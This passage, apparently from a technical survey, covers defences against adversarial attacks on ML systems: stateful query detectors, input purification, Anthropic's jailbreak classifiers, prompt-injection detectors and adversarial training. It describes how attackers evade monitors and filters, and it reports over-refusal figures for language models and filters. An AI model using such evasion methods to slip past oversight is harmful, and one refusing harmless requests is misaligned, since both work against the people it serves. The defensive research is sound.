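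3. If the similarity to any earlier query exceeds a threshold (0.9 for larger images and 0.95 for small ones), the detector raises an alarm.
4. The system can then reject the query, slow down or ban the account, or return the answer it gave to the earlier query. Returning the old answer gives the attacker no new information.

The researchers estimate that storing fingerprints for a million users with 100 queries each would take only about 190 gigabytes, or half that with less precise numbers. The detector compares queries across all accounts because an attacker can open several. The scheme in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) compared each query only with earlier ones from the same account, so attackers could easily evade it by using multiple accounts.

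Later detectors use more than the similarity between two images. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each query to the most similar earlier one and adds up the similarities along the resulting chains. The total grows even if an attacker keeps the similarity of each pair just below a detection threshold.

In *Mind the Gap*, Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025) measure the change from each query to the next and the angle between successive changes. Many attacks add random noise to the same image to find which direction helps the attack. In an image with thousands of pixels, three such noise patterns, u₁, u₂ and u₃, are almost perpendicular to one another and have almost the same length, which can be set to 1. The two changes between queries are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. Their dot product is about −1 and each has length about √2, so the cosine of the angle between them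 is about −0.5. The cosines for ordinary queries are widely scattered, while those for this kind of attack peak at −0.5.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, add a check on the model's scores. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the scores tend to follow a trend. Pictures from a fixed camera may be as similar to each other as an attacker's queries are, but their scores should vary without a trend. The detector collects at least 15 similar queries and raises an alarm only if a statistical test shows that successive scores are correlated.

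### How well stateful detectors work

The four detectors did well in their designers' tests. The last column gives the success rate of an adaptive attack called OARS, which uses a detector's rejections to find queries that will avoid detection.

| Detector | Attack detection | False alarms on harmless images | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 96% | 0.04% on mixed images, 0.23% on video frames | 4% on average, 20% at worst |
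| Wang, Chen and colleagues | 97% within 3 queries, 99% within 5 | Not among the three main measures | 0% |
| Park and colleagues | Over 99% | 0 to 0.03% on varied images, 1.3% on aerial infrared images, 18% on film frames | 0 to 5% |
| Lee and colleagues | 98 to 100% | Up to 6% on average in mixed traffic, none in a separate test of 50-image sequences | 0% within 50,000 queries |

The 6% figure is hard to interpret because Lee and colleagues define it in one place as the share of harmless queries that the detector flags, and in another as the share of flagged queries that are harmless. A rate of 6% would make the detector unusable on a busy system under the first definition, but would be excellent under the second.

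False alarms depend heavily on what the system normally receives. In tests by Li and colleagues, two older detectors, Blacklight and PIHA, rarely flagged varied photographs, but on video frames of faces they raised false alarms on 32% and 24% of queries. A detector that suits a website for uploaded photographs may therefore be useless for a fixed camera. Changing the threshold does not remove the problem. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on detection rates and analyses the trade-off between detection and false alarms.

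The results against adaptive attackers also need caution. OARS, which appeared in 2023, was designed to evade earlier detectors, so it may not be fully adapted to the newer ones. Park and colleagues went further and tested an attacker who mixes ordinary queries with the attack. Their detector caught every attack at up to 1.5 ordinary queries for each attack query, but almost none at ten to one. Adding a step that removes unrelated images brought detection back above 99%. Wang, Chen and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector and still detected the attack within five queries.

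Even the standard test gives inconsistent results. Three of the teams ran the same two versions of OARS against Blacklight, on the same set of small images. The attacks succeeded 82% and 98% of the time in the tests by Li and colleagues, every time in those by Wang, Chen and colleagues, and never in those by Lee and colleagues. The tests differed in settings such as the number of queries allowed. An operator therefore can't rely on a published rate without repeating the test on its own system.

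Any detector that needs a long series of queries has difficulty catching attacks that use very few. The detector by Li and colleagues takes about 20 queries to raise an alarm, and the adaptive attacks that did best against it sometimes succeeded within ten. It also clears its memory every 24 hours to save space, so an attacker can stop before the alarm and continue the next day. The researchers calculate that an average attack of 6,721 queries would take 333 days this way. But by the same calculation, the fastest attack in their tests, which needed 167 queries on average, would take about eight days.

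An operator can also make the model's answers less useful to an attacker, for example by slightly altering the scores while leaving the decision unchanged. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) showed that an adaptive attacker could still reduce a model's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5% when it used an earlier defence of this type. They developed a stronger defence, but it has no effect on attackers who use only the final decision.

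### Attacks that leave no series of queries

Query monitoring can't detect trial and error on another model. An attacker who prepares an adversarial example on a similar model may send only one query to the real system. Wang, Chen and colleagues state that their detector can't stop such attacks, and *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* recommends combining stateful detection with defences against transferred examples.

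Monitoring may detect an attacker who is querying the target model to build a copy of it, before the attack itself begins. It won't help if the attacker starts from a public base model or buys the same product and tests it privately.

Attacks that use physical objects pose a similar problem. Someone who paints a pattern on a vehicle can test it on another camera and show it to the target only once. The target's camera may then record hundreds of similar frames, but it does the same for any ordinary vehicle that stays in view. So the absence of alarms from a stateful detector is not evidence that nobody is attacking the system.

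### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Let p be the share of inputs that are attacks, d the share of attacks the detector catches, and f the share of harmless inputs it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are real is

d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless inputs. In a million inputs, it catches 99 of the 100 attacks but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless inputs. Only about 1% of its 10,098 alarms are real.

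If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, a service that handles a million inputs a day would need about 840 hours of checking a day, or about 120 people working seven hours each. At 400 cases a day, one person could easily check the four daily alarms, but a real one would arrive only about every 25 days. After 100 false alarms in a row, that person may not look carefully at the next one. Rao and colleagues also report that organisations have trouble hiring and training qualified people for this work.

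Reducing false alarms usually helps more than catching the last few attacks. On mixed images, Li and colleagues measured 96% detection and 0.04% false alarms. At those rates, if 100 of a million inputs were attacks, there would be 96 real alarms and about 400 false ones, so 19% of alarms would be real. In their experiments 98% of alarms were real, but attacks made up 1% of the queries, so that figure doesn't apply to a system where attacks are rarer.

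A second check can remove many false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would leave about 98 real alarms and 100 false ones. But two checks based on the same features often make the same mistakes. Grouping similar alarms also reduces the work, since a thousand similar queries may be part of one attack and need only one investigation.

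The same numbers are a reason not to block every flagged input automatically. In the first example, doing so would stop 99 attacks and refuse 9,999 harmless inputs. This may be acceptable if a refused user can try again, but not if the refusal delays treatment or a benefit payment. Blocking also gives an adaptive attacker feedback. An attacker may also send harmless but similar queries to overwhelm the detector.

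Returning an earlier answer does less harm to ordinary users, except where small differences matter, as between two scans of the same patient taken a month apart. For decisions that are hard to reverse, it is usually better to send the case to a person and limit the account's query rate in the meantime.

### From an alarm to a training example

Participants in the NIST workshops said it was often unclear what an organisation should do after detecting an anomaly. To make an alarm useful for retraining, staff first save the full record and rerun the input on the same version of the model. Someone who knows the subject then determines the correct answer, preferably without seeing the model's answer. The resulting case contains the input, the correct answer, and a judgement on whether the input was an attack and, if so, what kind.

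Developers should keep some confirmed attacks for testing the new version instead of training on all of them. Confirmed false alarms are also useful, because they show where the detector's threshold is too strict. Developers should keep unconfirmed cases out of the training data, since an attacker may be trying to introduce false labels.

Finding out the correct answers, or ground truth, is the difficult part of monitoring. Rao and colleagues quote a source that describes these labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". If true outcomes arrive after 90 days, today's error rate describes the model as it was 90 days ago, perhaps before its last update. Developers can retrain the model on an attack sooner only if an expert can determine the correct answer from the input alone.

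A successful attack can prevent the true outcome from ever becoming known. If an altered document causes a fraud detector to classify a false claim as genuine, nobody investigates the claim, and the wrong answer looks correct in the records. A model retrained only on cases that raised alarms would learn mainly about attacks that the monitoring can already detect.

Checking a random sample of all decisions avoids this bias but finds rare attacks slowly. If staff check 1% of 400 daily cases and attackers manipulate 0.5% of cases, the sample will include a manipulated case about once every 50 days. If attackers manipulate only one case in 10,000, a manipulated case will take almost seven years on average to appear in the sample.

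## Filtering and cleaning inputs

Once monitoring has revealed an attack, operators often respond first by adding an input filter, which blocks, flags or cleans inputs before the model acts on them. A filter is usually the fastest security update because it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the developer doesn't have to retrain the network or check whether retraining has changed its answers to unrelated cases. An organisation that rents its model can install a filter without seeing the weights, and can switch it off if it causes problems.

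A filter still changes the system. If the model computes f(x), the model and filter together compute f(g(x)), and an attacker can adapt to the combination. The system may also refuse or misread ordinary users' inputs that it used to handle. An operator can measure this in advance with a shadow deployment, in which the filter processes live traffic but nobody acts on its outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a month-long shadow deployment of a filter for one of Anthropic's language models.

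### Detectors that reject inputs

A detector checks each input and either passes it to the model or rejects it. Many detectors apply a statistical test to the features a neural network computes, much like the scores for unusual inputs in the previous section. Accepted inputs reach the model unchanged, so a detector harms ordinary cases only when it rejects them by mistake. A detector fails when an attacker finds an input that fools the model and also passes the detector's test.

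Detecting adversarial inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly, even though a detector only has to flag an input and doesn't have to identify its correct class. Tramèr (2022) proved this in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* by showing how to turn any robust detector into a robust classifier.

In this proof, a detector is robust on an image x at distance ε if it meets two conditions. It classifies x correctly, and for every altered version within ε it either gives the correct answer or rejects the image. Now suppose an attacker has moved x by up to ε/2, producing x̂. The following classifier uses the detector to find the right answer:

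1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts the image, return its answer.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return its answer for that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Within ε of x, the detector's answer is correct on every image it accepts. If it accepts x̂ in step 1, its answer is therefore correct, because x̂ is at most ε/2 from x. If it rejects x̂, the search in step 2 always finds an image that the detector accepts, because x is itself accepted and lies within ε/2 of x̂. The search may find a different image, but that image is at most ε/2 from x̂ and so at most ε from x, which means the detector's answer on it is also correct. The new classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 on every image for which the detector is robust at ε.

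This classifier is useless in practice because its search is too large. Trying only three values per pixel in a 10,000-pixel image would mean checking 3^10,000 images, a number with 4,772 digits.

### Why strong detection claims are suspect

The impractical classifier is still useful for judging published claims because it needs no more training data than the detector. Tramèr cites evidence that a lack of data, rather than of computing power, limits the robustness of today's classifiers. If so, a detector with 90% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 would be as surprising as a classifier with 90% at ε = 4/255. The best classifier known in 2021 that used no extra training data reached about 79% at ε = 4/255 on a standard set of small photographs.

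Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than the best ones known in 2021. One detector, for example, had these error rates at ε = 4, measured as straight-line distance:

- The underlying classifier got 5% of ordinary images wrong.
- The detector missed up to 19% of attacks.
- It rejected up to 20% of ordinary images.

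The detector would be robust on at least 100 − 5 − 19 − 20 = 56% of images, even if none of these errors overlapped. This implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at ε = 2, whereas the best known classifier reached 10%.

The most likely explanation is weak testing, as with the thirteen defences in the first section. Most of the designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and other researchers had already broken many of these detectors with adaptive attacks.

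The result does not prove any particular claim false, since someone might find a way to turn extra computing into robustness. It also requires a measure of distance in which a direct route is never longer than a detour. The usual measure for a printed patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, doesn't meet this condition.

Robustness figures backed by a mathematical proof closely match the theory. The best certified detector was robust on 37% of images at ε = 8/255, and the best certified classifier was robust on 39% at half that distance.

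*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) later used the same idea to build a defence that can reject inputs and also adapts the model to each batch of incoming inputs without using their correct answers. Its robust accuracy on small photographs was 73.9%, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier at the same ε. The comparison somewhat favours the new system, because a rejected attack counts as a success. The system also has to train while in use, so it lacks the main practical advantage of a filter.

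### Compression and other simple transformations

A transformation takes an image and returns a slightly degraded copy. JPEG compression discards fine detail, blurring averages neighbouring pixels, and bit-depth reduction rounds each brightness value to one of a few levels. This is meant to remove the attacker's small changes along with the detail. Transformations need little computation and don't reject anyone's input.

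Rounding shows why this can fail. With eight levels, neighbouring levels are about 0.14 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. If pixel values are spread evenly between the levels, rounding removes an attacker's increase of 0.01 about 93% of the time. In the other 7% of cases, the pixel rounds to the next level up and the change grows to 0.14. The average change is still 0.01, so the attacker would still shift the score by about 5 in the linear model with 10,000 inputs from the first section.

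Deep networks benefit more from input transformations, mainly when the attacker has not planned for them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment on a model that reads web pages as images. JPEG compression reduced the attack success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, but an adaptive attack raised it to 53.3%.

An attacker doesn't need to know the exact compression level to weaken this defence. In tests by Lin and colleagues on photographs containing text, a model protected by heavy compression was 66.9% accurate under attack. Accuracy fell to 57.1% when they added an attack prepared for a wider range of compression levels. Websites routinely shrink and compress pictures, so anyone attacking through a web page already has a reason to prepare for compression.

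### Purification with a generative model

Purification tries to rebuild a clean version of the input. Most recent purifiers use a diffusion model, a neural network trained to turn noisy images into realistic ones. The purifier first adds random noise to the input x:

noisy image = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

The number α lies between 0 and 1, and a lower α means more noise. With α = 0.9, an attacker's change of 0.03 shrinks to about 0.028, while the typical noise is about 0.32, about eleven times as large. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, ideally along with the attacker's change, and the classifier receives the result.

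The operator has to choose how much noise to add, because in the *ADBM* (2024) experiments more noise steadily increased robustness but reduced accuracy on clean images. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that purifiers mostly smooth or redirect the attacker's changes and rarely restore the original image.

Diffusion models also tend to generate images similar to their training data. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) warns that the resulting harm may not show up in clean accuracy when the test images come from the same source as the training images. An operator with specialised images, such as scans or aerial photographs, therefore needs to test a purifier on those images.

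Early robustness figures for purifiers were much too high. Two well-known purifiers, DiffPure and GDMP, had robust accuracies of 70.64% and 90.10% in their designers' tests. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) repeated the tests with more accurate calculations and measured 55.96% and 40.97%. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) used a different attack and measured only 24.06% for GDMP.

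*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found errors in the software used for earlier tests and a problem with how researchers counted successful attacks. Purification adds random noise, so the same image may fool the classifier on one try and not on the next. Earlier tests usually purified each attacked image once, but an attacker who can resubmit an image needs only one success. When a single misclassification among ten purified copies counted as a success for the attacker, robust accuracy fell to 17.19% for DiffPure and 7.03% for GDMP.

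Taking a majority vote over the ten copies raised these figures to 39.45% and 16.8%. Kassis and colleagues then tried another attack, limited by a measure of visual similarity instead of ε. It reduced robust accuracy to between 0% and 3.13% for every combination of purifier and classifier they tested, even with majority voting. They attribute this to the purifier being a neural network itself, which an attacker can manipulate as well as the classifier behind it.

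*TARO* (2026) presents a newer purifier that stayed substantially more robust under this attack, while two standard purifiers scored 0.0%. So far only its designers have reported this result, and the history of DiffPure and GDMP is a reason to wait for independent tests.

Purification can still be much better than compression. Lin and colleagues built an agent that looks at a web page with five products and chooses the one the user asked for. The attacker visibly altered the photo of a wrong product to make the agent choose it. Without a defence, the strongest group of attacks succeeded on 37 of 60 pages.

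| Defence | Accuracy lost on unaltered pages | Accuracy when the attacker doesn't know the defence | Accuracy under an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added random noise | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Four-step purifier | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Same purifier with more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

With only 60 attacked pages, most of these figures are uncertain by around ten points in either direction. The adaptive results for the purifiers are also upper bounds, because Lin and colleagues sampled the purifier's randomness less thoroughly than Kassis and colleagues did, and a more thorough attack might do better.

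In the same experiments, the accuracy lost to purification depended heavily on how it was set up. Most diffusion models work at a fixed image size, and shrinking photographs to that size reduced the agent's accuracy on questions about text by 35.7 points. Purifying the photographs in overlapping tiles at full size, and taking a vote over 20 purified copies, reduced the loss to 4.0 points.

Each copy took 1.41 seconds on a high-end graphics processor, so 20 copies would take about 28 seconds if processed one after another. The original 200-step version of the purifier took 63.7 seconds per copy. Such delays may be acceptable for a document that can wait a minute, but not for video from a moving vehicle.

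### Classifiers around a language model

Companies that offer language models use filters to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get forbidden output from a model. An input classifier reads the user's request, and an output classifier reads the reply as the model produces it. If either finds forbidden content, the system refuses the request or stops the reply. Anthropic trained its version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is allowed and what is not.

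*Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI hardware, reports that in Anthropic's evaluation the classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on live traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The extra computing depends mostly on how much text the classifiers read, because they generate almost none. A classifier that generates written reasoning before its verdict needs more computing.

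Cunningham and colleagues later found two classes of attack that got past classifiers examining the request and the reply separately. They responded with a single classifier that reads each reply together with the request. To reduce computation, they then put a less demanding classifier in front of it. This first classifier passes suspicious exchanges on for closer examination instead of refusing them.

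In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a small linear model that takes the language model's internal activity as input. It sent about 5.5% of live traffic to the second stage. Installing a probe requires access to the language model's internals, so a customer who rents the model can't add one.

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each version. They counted a serious weakness when a single attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

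| System | Computing cost relative to the first system | Serious weaknesses found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

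The first system adds about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, while the last adds less than 1%, which agrees with the estimate of roughly 1% in *Exstill*.

The evidence on robustness is weaker because few weaknesses were found. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 1.7 weaknesses on average, and one or none nearly half the time, so the last system may be no more robust than the one before it. Together, the three newer systems had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, which is less than half the first system's rate, and that difference is harder to attribute to chance.

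Most of the fall in the refusal rate, from 0.38% in the original evaluation to 0.05%, doesn't come from the new architecture. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, its refusal rate was only 0.073%.

Nobody in the paid programme found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions in half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, experts outside the programme, using automated tools and substantial effort, found attacks on the two-stage version that worked across questions. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) notes that such filters in general can also miss a harmful aim that emerges gradually over several messages, none of which looks harmful by itself.

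### Detectors for prompt injection

A language-model agent also needs protection from the material it retrieves. A prompt-injection detector scans each email, web page or database record before it reaches the agent. If the item seems to contain planted instructions, the detector drops it or stops the task. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen such detectors on three benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates office, travel and banking tasks, τ-bench simulates customer service, and BIPIA contains emails, tables and programming questions.

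The table shows five of the detectors. The second column uses each detector's normal threshold. For the other columns, Liu set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of harmless inputs.

| Detector | AgentDojo tasks stopped by false alarms | Detection on AgentDojo | Detection on τ-bench | Detection on BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
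| Prismor | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard did best on BIPIA, but its developers had trained it on more than 1,000 inputs from that benchmark. It misses almost every injection on AgentDojo and classifies the harmless message "Password updated." as an attack with high confidence. Horizon-Labs did best on the two agent benchmarks after training on similar material, although Liu found no overlap between its training data and the benchmarks. Detectors seem to work on inputs in the same format as their training data, and training on the text of an attack doesn't seem to help much if the attack arrives in a different format.

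All the attacks came from public benchmarks, so the detection rates are upper bounds. Tramèr's proof can't be used to check such claims, because it applies only to attacks that stay within a fixed distance of an original input, and people who write injections don't have to do that.

False alarms were more predictable. Detectors that flagged many harmless inputs on one agent benchmark usually did so on the other, but their false alarms on ordinary prose were a poor predictor of those on agent inputs. An operator can therefore learn a lot about a detector's false alarms by running it on harmless records from the operator's own agent before buying it.

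False alarms also add up over a task. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of harmless records on AgentDojo, where a task involves about 3.5 records on average. If the errors were independent, it would interrupt about 71% of tasks (1 − 0.699^3.5), close to the 69.1% that Liu measured. By the same calculation, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would interrupt about 39% of tasks with 50 records.

### Legitimate users whose inputs look unusual

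Filters classify inputs partly by how much they resemble attacks, so they make more mistakes with people whose ordinary inputs share some of the same features. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to "kill" a computer process. The paper's filter wrongly flagged 4.80% of harmless prompts containing such words.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several filters on harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injections. One of them, Granite, flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three.

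Published false-refusal rates depend on who sends the prompts. In *HE-Guardrail*, the filter Llama Guard rejected 1.83% of 1,805 harmless prompts. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports 0.1% for a later version, Llama Guard 4, on a different set of prompts. An operator cannot learn the rate among its own users from either figure.

People who work in sensitive fields are among those most affected by refusals of harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues set their probe and their other classifiers to refuse the same share of general conversations, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Models can also refuse without a separate filter. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 82.8% of toxin sequences and 37.6% of harmless biological ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of them.

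An average can hide such differences, so operators need to measure rejections separately for each group. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) uses a quantity called coverage, the share of inputs that the system answers. If s(x) is the score of input x and τ the lowest score the system accepts, the coverage of group g is

C_g(τ) = share of inputs from group g with s(x) ≥ τ

If a filter rejects 1% of all harmless inputs and one group makes up 5% of users, the filter could be rejecting 10% of that group's inputs and only about 0.5% of everyone else's. Filters that reject inputs when the model is unsure are especially likely to have this problem. As *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) explains, small groups contribute few training examples, so models tend to be less confident about them.

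### Why rejection needs a fallback

Under Tramèr's definition, a detector succeeds if it rejects an altered image. This is reasonable for a test of robustness, but the person who submitted the image still has no decision. That person may be the victim, if someone else altered the image to get it rejected. Operators therefore need another way to decide rejected cases, such as human review, a second sensor or a fresh copy of the document.

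There is some evidence that people can review altered images accurately. Lin and colleagues asked two people to identify the products in altered and unaltered photos. Both people were at least as accurate on the altered photos, even though the changes were visible. Text can be harder to review, because a web page may contain instructions that the model reads but a person looking at the page doesn't see. Reviewers need to see the text exactly as the model received it. For purified images, they need to see both the original and the cleaned copy.

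Sending rejected inputs to human review can create a new inequality. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines systems in which the model rejects a case when it is unsure, and a person decides without a prediction. If the model is unsure more often about one group, a person will decide more of that group's cases. This difference in process may matter under discrimination law, and members of the group may also wait longer. An operator should therefore count rejections and compare waiting times and outcomes between rejected and accepted cases.

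The fallback also needs enough staff for days when rejections rise. If a system handles 400 cases a day, rejects 2% of them, and each review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take two hours a day. If a new camera or document template pushes rejections to 20%, the reviews take 20 hours, a full day's work for about three people. An operator without those staff has to let the queue grow or loosen the threshold, possibly while an attack is still under way.

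## Retraining a model against a newly found attack

A filter leaves the weakness in the network, so anyone who gets past the filter can still exploit it. To reduce the weakness, the developer has to change the weights. The standard method is adversarial training, which generates new adversarial examples against the current version of the model at every training step and trains the model on them.

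### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has altered every input:

minimise over θ: average over all cases of [ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(y, f_θ(x′)) ]

The part in brackets is the evasion attack from the first section. Researchers call the whole expression a min-max problem because the inner search raises the loss by changing the input and the outer search lowers it by changing the weights.

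One training step works as follows, with the settings that Dai and colleagues used for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, or about 3% of the brightness range:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct answers.
2. For each image, compute whether the loss would rise if each pixel became brighter or darker. Move every pixel by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel is now more than 8/255 from its original value, move it back to the limit.
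4. Carry out steps 2 and 3 ten times in all.
5. Compute the loss on the altered images, still using the original correct answers, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it.

Ordinary training needs only the last step. Each round of step 2 takes about as much computation as the weight adjustment, so adversarial training with these settings takes about eleven times as much as ordinary training. Ten rounds don't always find the worst alteration, so a more thorough attack may still succeed. The same procedure can train a model against other attacks, such as printed patches, with a different rule for the allowed changes.

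The first section's linear model with 10,000 inputs shows why clean accuracy tends to fall. Suppose each input favours the correct answer by 0.006 on average. With weights of 0.05, the inputs together add 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.006 = 3 to the correct answer's score. An attacker who can change each input by 0.01 takes away 5, which leaves −2. On altered images the model would do better without these inputs, so adversarial training pushes their weights towards zero. The model then also loses the 3 they added on ordinary images.

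### The cost in accuracy and computing

Papers on robust models usually don't report how accurate an ordinary model of the same design would be. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the accuracy of 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with that of ordinary models of the same design. The table gives averages for three benchmarks. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000 classes.

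| Benchmark | Largest change per pixel | Clean accuracy lost | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 7.6 points | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 17.5 points | 32.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 8.5 points | 46.7% |

For about half of the models, Bunzel had to use a related design for the comparison rather than an exact match. If only exact matches are counted, the loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points, while the losses on the other two datasets hardly change.

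Raff and colleagues assumed in their calculation that a hardened model resists attacks completely. These averages allow a more realistic version. Suppose every attack succeeds against an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, while a hardened one classifies 53.4% of attacked inputs correctly. If all errors are equally harmful, hardening reduces total harm only when attacks make up more than about 12% of inputs. If errors caused by attacks are 100 times as harmful as other errors, the threshold falls to about 0.14%.

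RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests classifiers with a standard set of four attacks and lowers a model's robust accuracy score when someone finds a stronger attack. In April 2026, the best model for CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%, compared with 0% and 94.78% for an ordinary model. For CIFAR-100, the best robust accuracy was only 42.66%, with a clean accuracy of 75.22%.

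Even these figures are upper bounds. One CIFAR-10 model scored 75.28% on the standard attacks, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to its design reduced its score to 73.10%. Another fell from 71.28% to 64.20%.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) introduced the leading CIFAR-10 model, which was trained with 300 million artificial images. The paper found that earlier leading methods used more computing than their level of robustness required. But it also predicts, using formulas fitted to many training runs, that the robust accuracy of existing methods on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% even with unlimited computing.

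Few organisations could afford to do this retraining themselves. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* points out that the best models are often very large and come from industrial laboratories with large computing budgets. A hospital or welfare agency would more likely start from a robust model that someone else has trained.

### Fine-tuning on each new attack

The leaderboard figures cover only small changes to pixel values. A new attack may alter images in another way, such as by slightly shifting parts of the picture, and a model trained against small pixel changes may have almost no resistance to it.

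Dai and colleagues proposed continual robust training as a compromise between retraining from scratch and leaving the model unchanged. The developer first uses adversarial training against the attacks known before release. When a new attack appears, the developer fine-tunes the model, continuing the training briefly from the existing weights. In the main experiments, the initial training took up to 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and each fine-tuning took 10.

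Dai and colleagues began with a CIFAR-10 model trained against an attack that limits the total size of the change across the image. The model classified 69.7% of images correctly under that attack, but only 2.08% under a new spatial attack that shifts pixels. Fine-tuning on the spatial attack raised accuracy against it to 54.5%. However, accuracy against the original attack fell to 45.45%, so an attacker who knew about the update could go back to that attack. Accuracy on unaltered images also fell, from 91.17% to 80.89%.

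### A penalty on how far the scores move

To reduce this loss, Dai and colleagues add a penalty to both stages of training. For each image x, let d(x) be the farthest an attack can move the model's scores:

d(x) = max over allowed x′ of ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖

The training algorithm then minimises the usual loss under attack plus λ times the average of d(x), where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The reason for the penalty is a bound on how much a model's losses under two attacks can differ. Let L₁ be the average loss under the more damaging attack, L₂ the average loss under the other, and d₁(x) and d₂(x) the distances by which they can move the scores. For n randomly drawn images, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

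L₁ − L₂ ≤ M · (average over the n images of [d₁(x) + d₂(x)]) + D

Here M is the maximum rate at which the loss can change with the scores. D allows for the chance that the images are unrepresentative, and equals B·√(ln(2/ρ) / 2n), where B is the largest possible loss. With 50,000 images and a probability of 95%, D is only about 0.006·B.

Both attacks start from the same unaltered image and the same scores. If one can move the scores by at most 0.3 and the other by at most 0.5, the resulting scores are at most 0.8 apart, so the losses can't differ much either. A model whose scores barely move under a known attack therefore meets one of two conditions for resisting an unknown one. The unknown attack must also move the scores very little, and the developer can't measure that in advance.

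The bound doesn't prove that a model will keep its old robustness after fine-tuning, because it compares two attacks on one model. It also applies to a loss that changes gradually, whereas the share of wrong answers jumps whenever a decision changes. A strong penalty can reduce clean accuracy, since a model that gave every image the same scores would have no penalty but would be useless.

The penalty worked well in the CIFAR-10 experiment. After fine-tuning on the spatial attack, accuracy against that attack reached 61.5%, while accuracy against the original attack fell only from 69.84% to 62.22%. Clean accuracy fell by about two points instead of ten.

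Much of the benefit came from including the penalty in the initial training. Before the update, the model already classified 48.23% of images correctly under the spatial attack, which it had never seen. Such a model gives its operator some protection during the exposure window, before anyone has started work on a fix.

The penalty slowed the forgetting but didn't stop it. Dai and colleagues then fine-tuned the same models on two more attacks, one that limits the change to each pixel and one that shifts colours, using only the newest attack each time. By the end, accuracy against the spatial attack was 25.77% with the penalty and 3.93% without it.

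### Replaying old attacks

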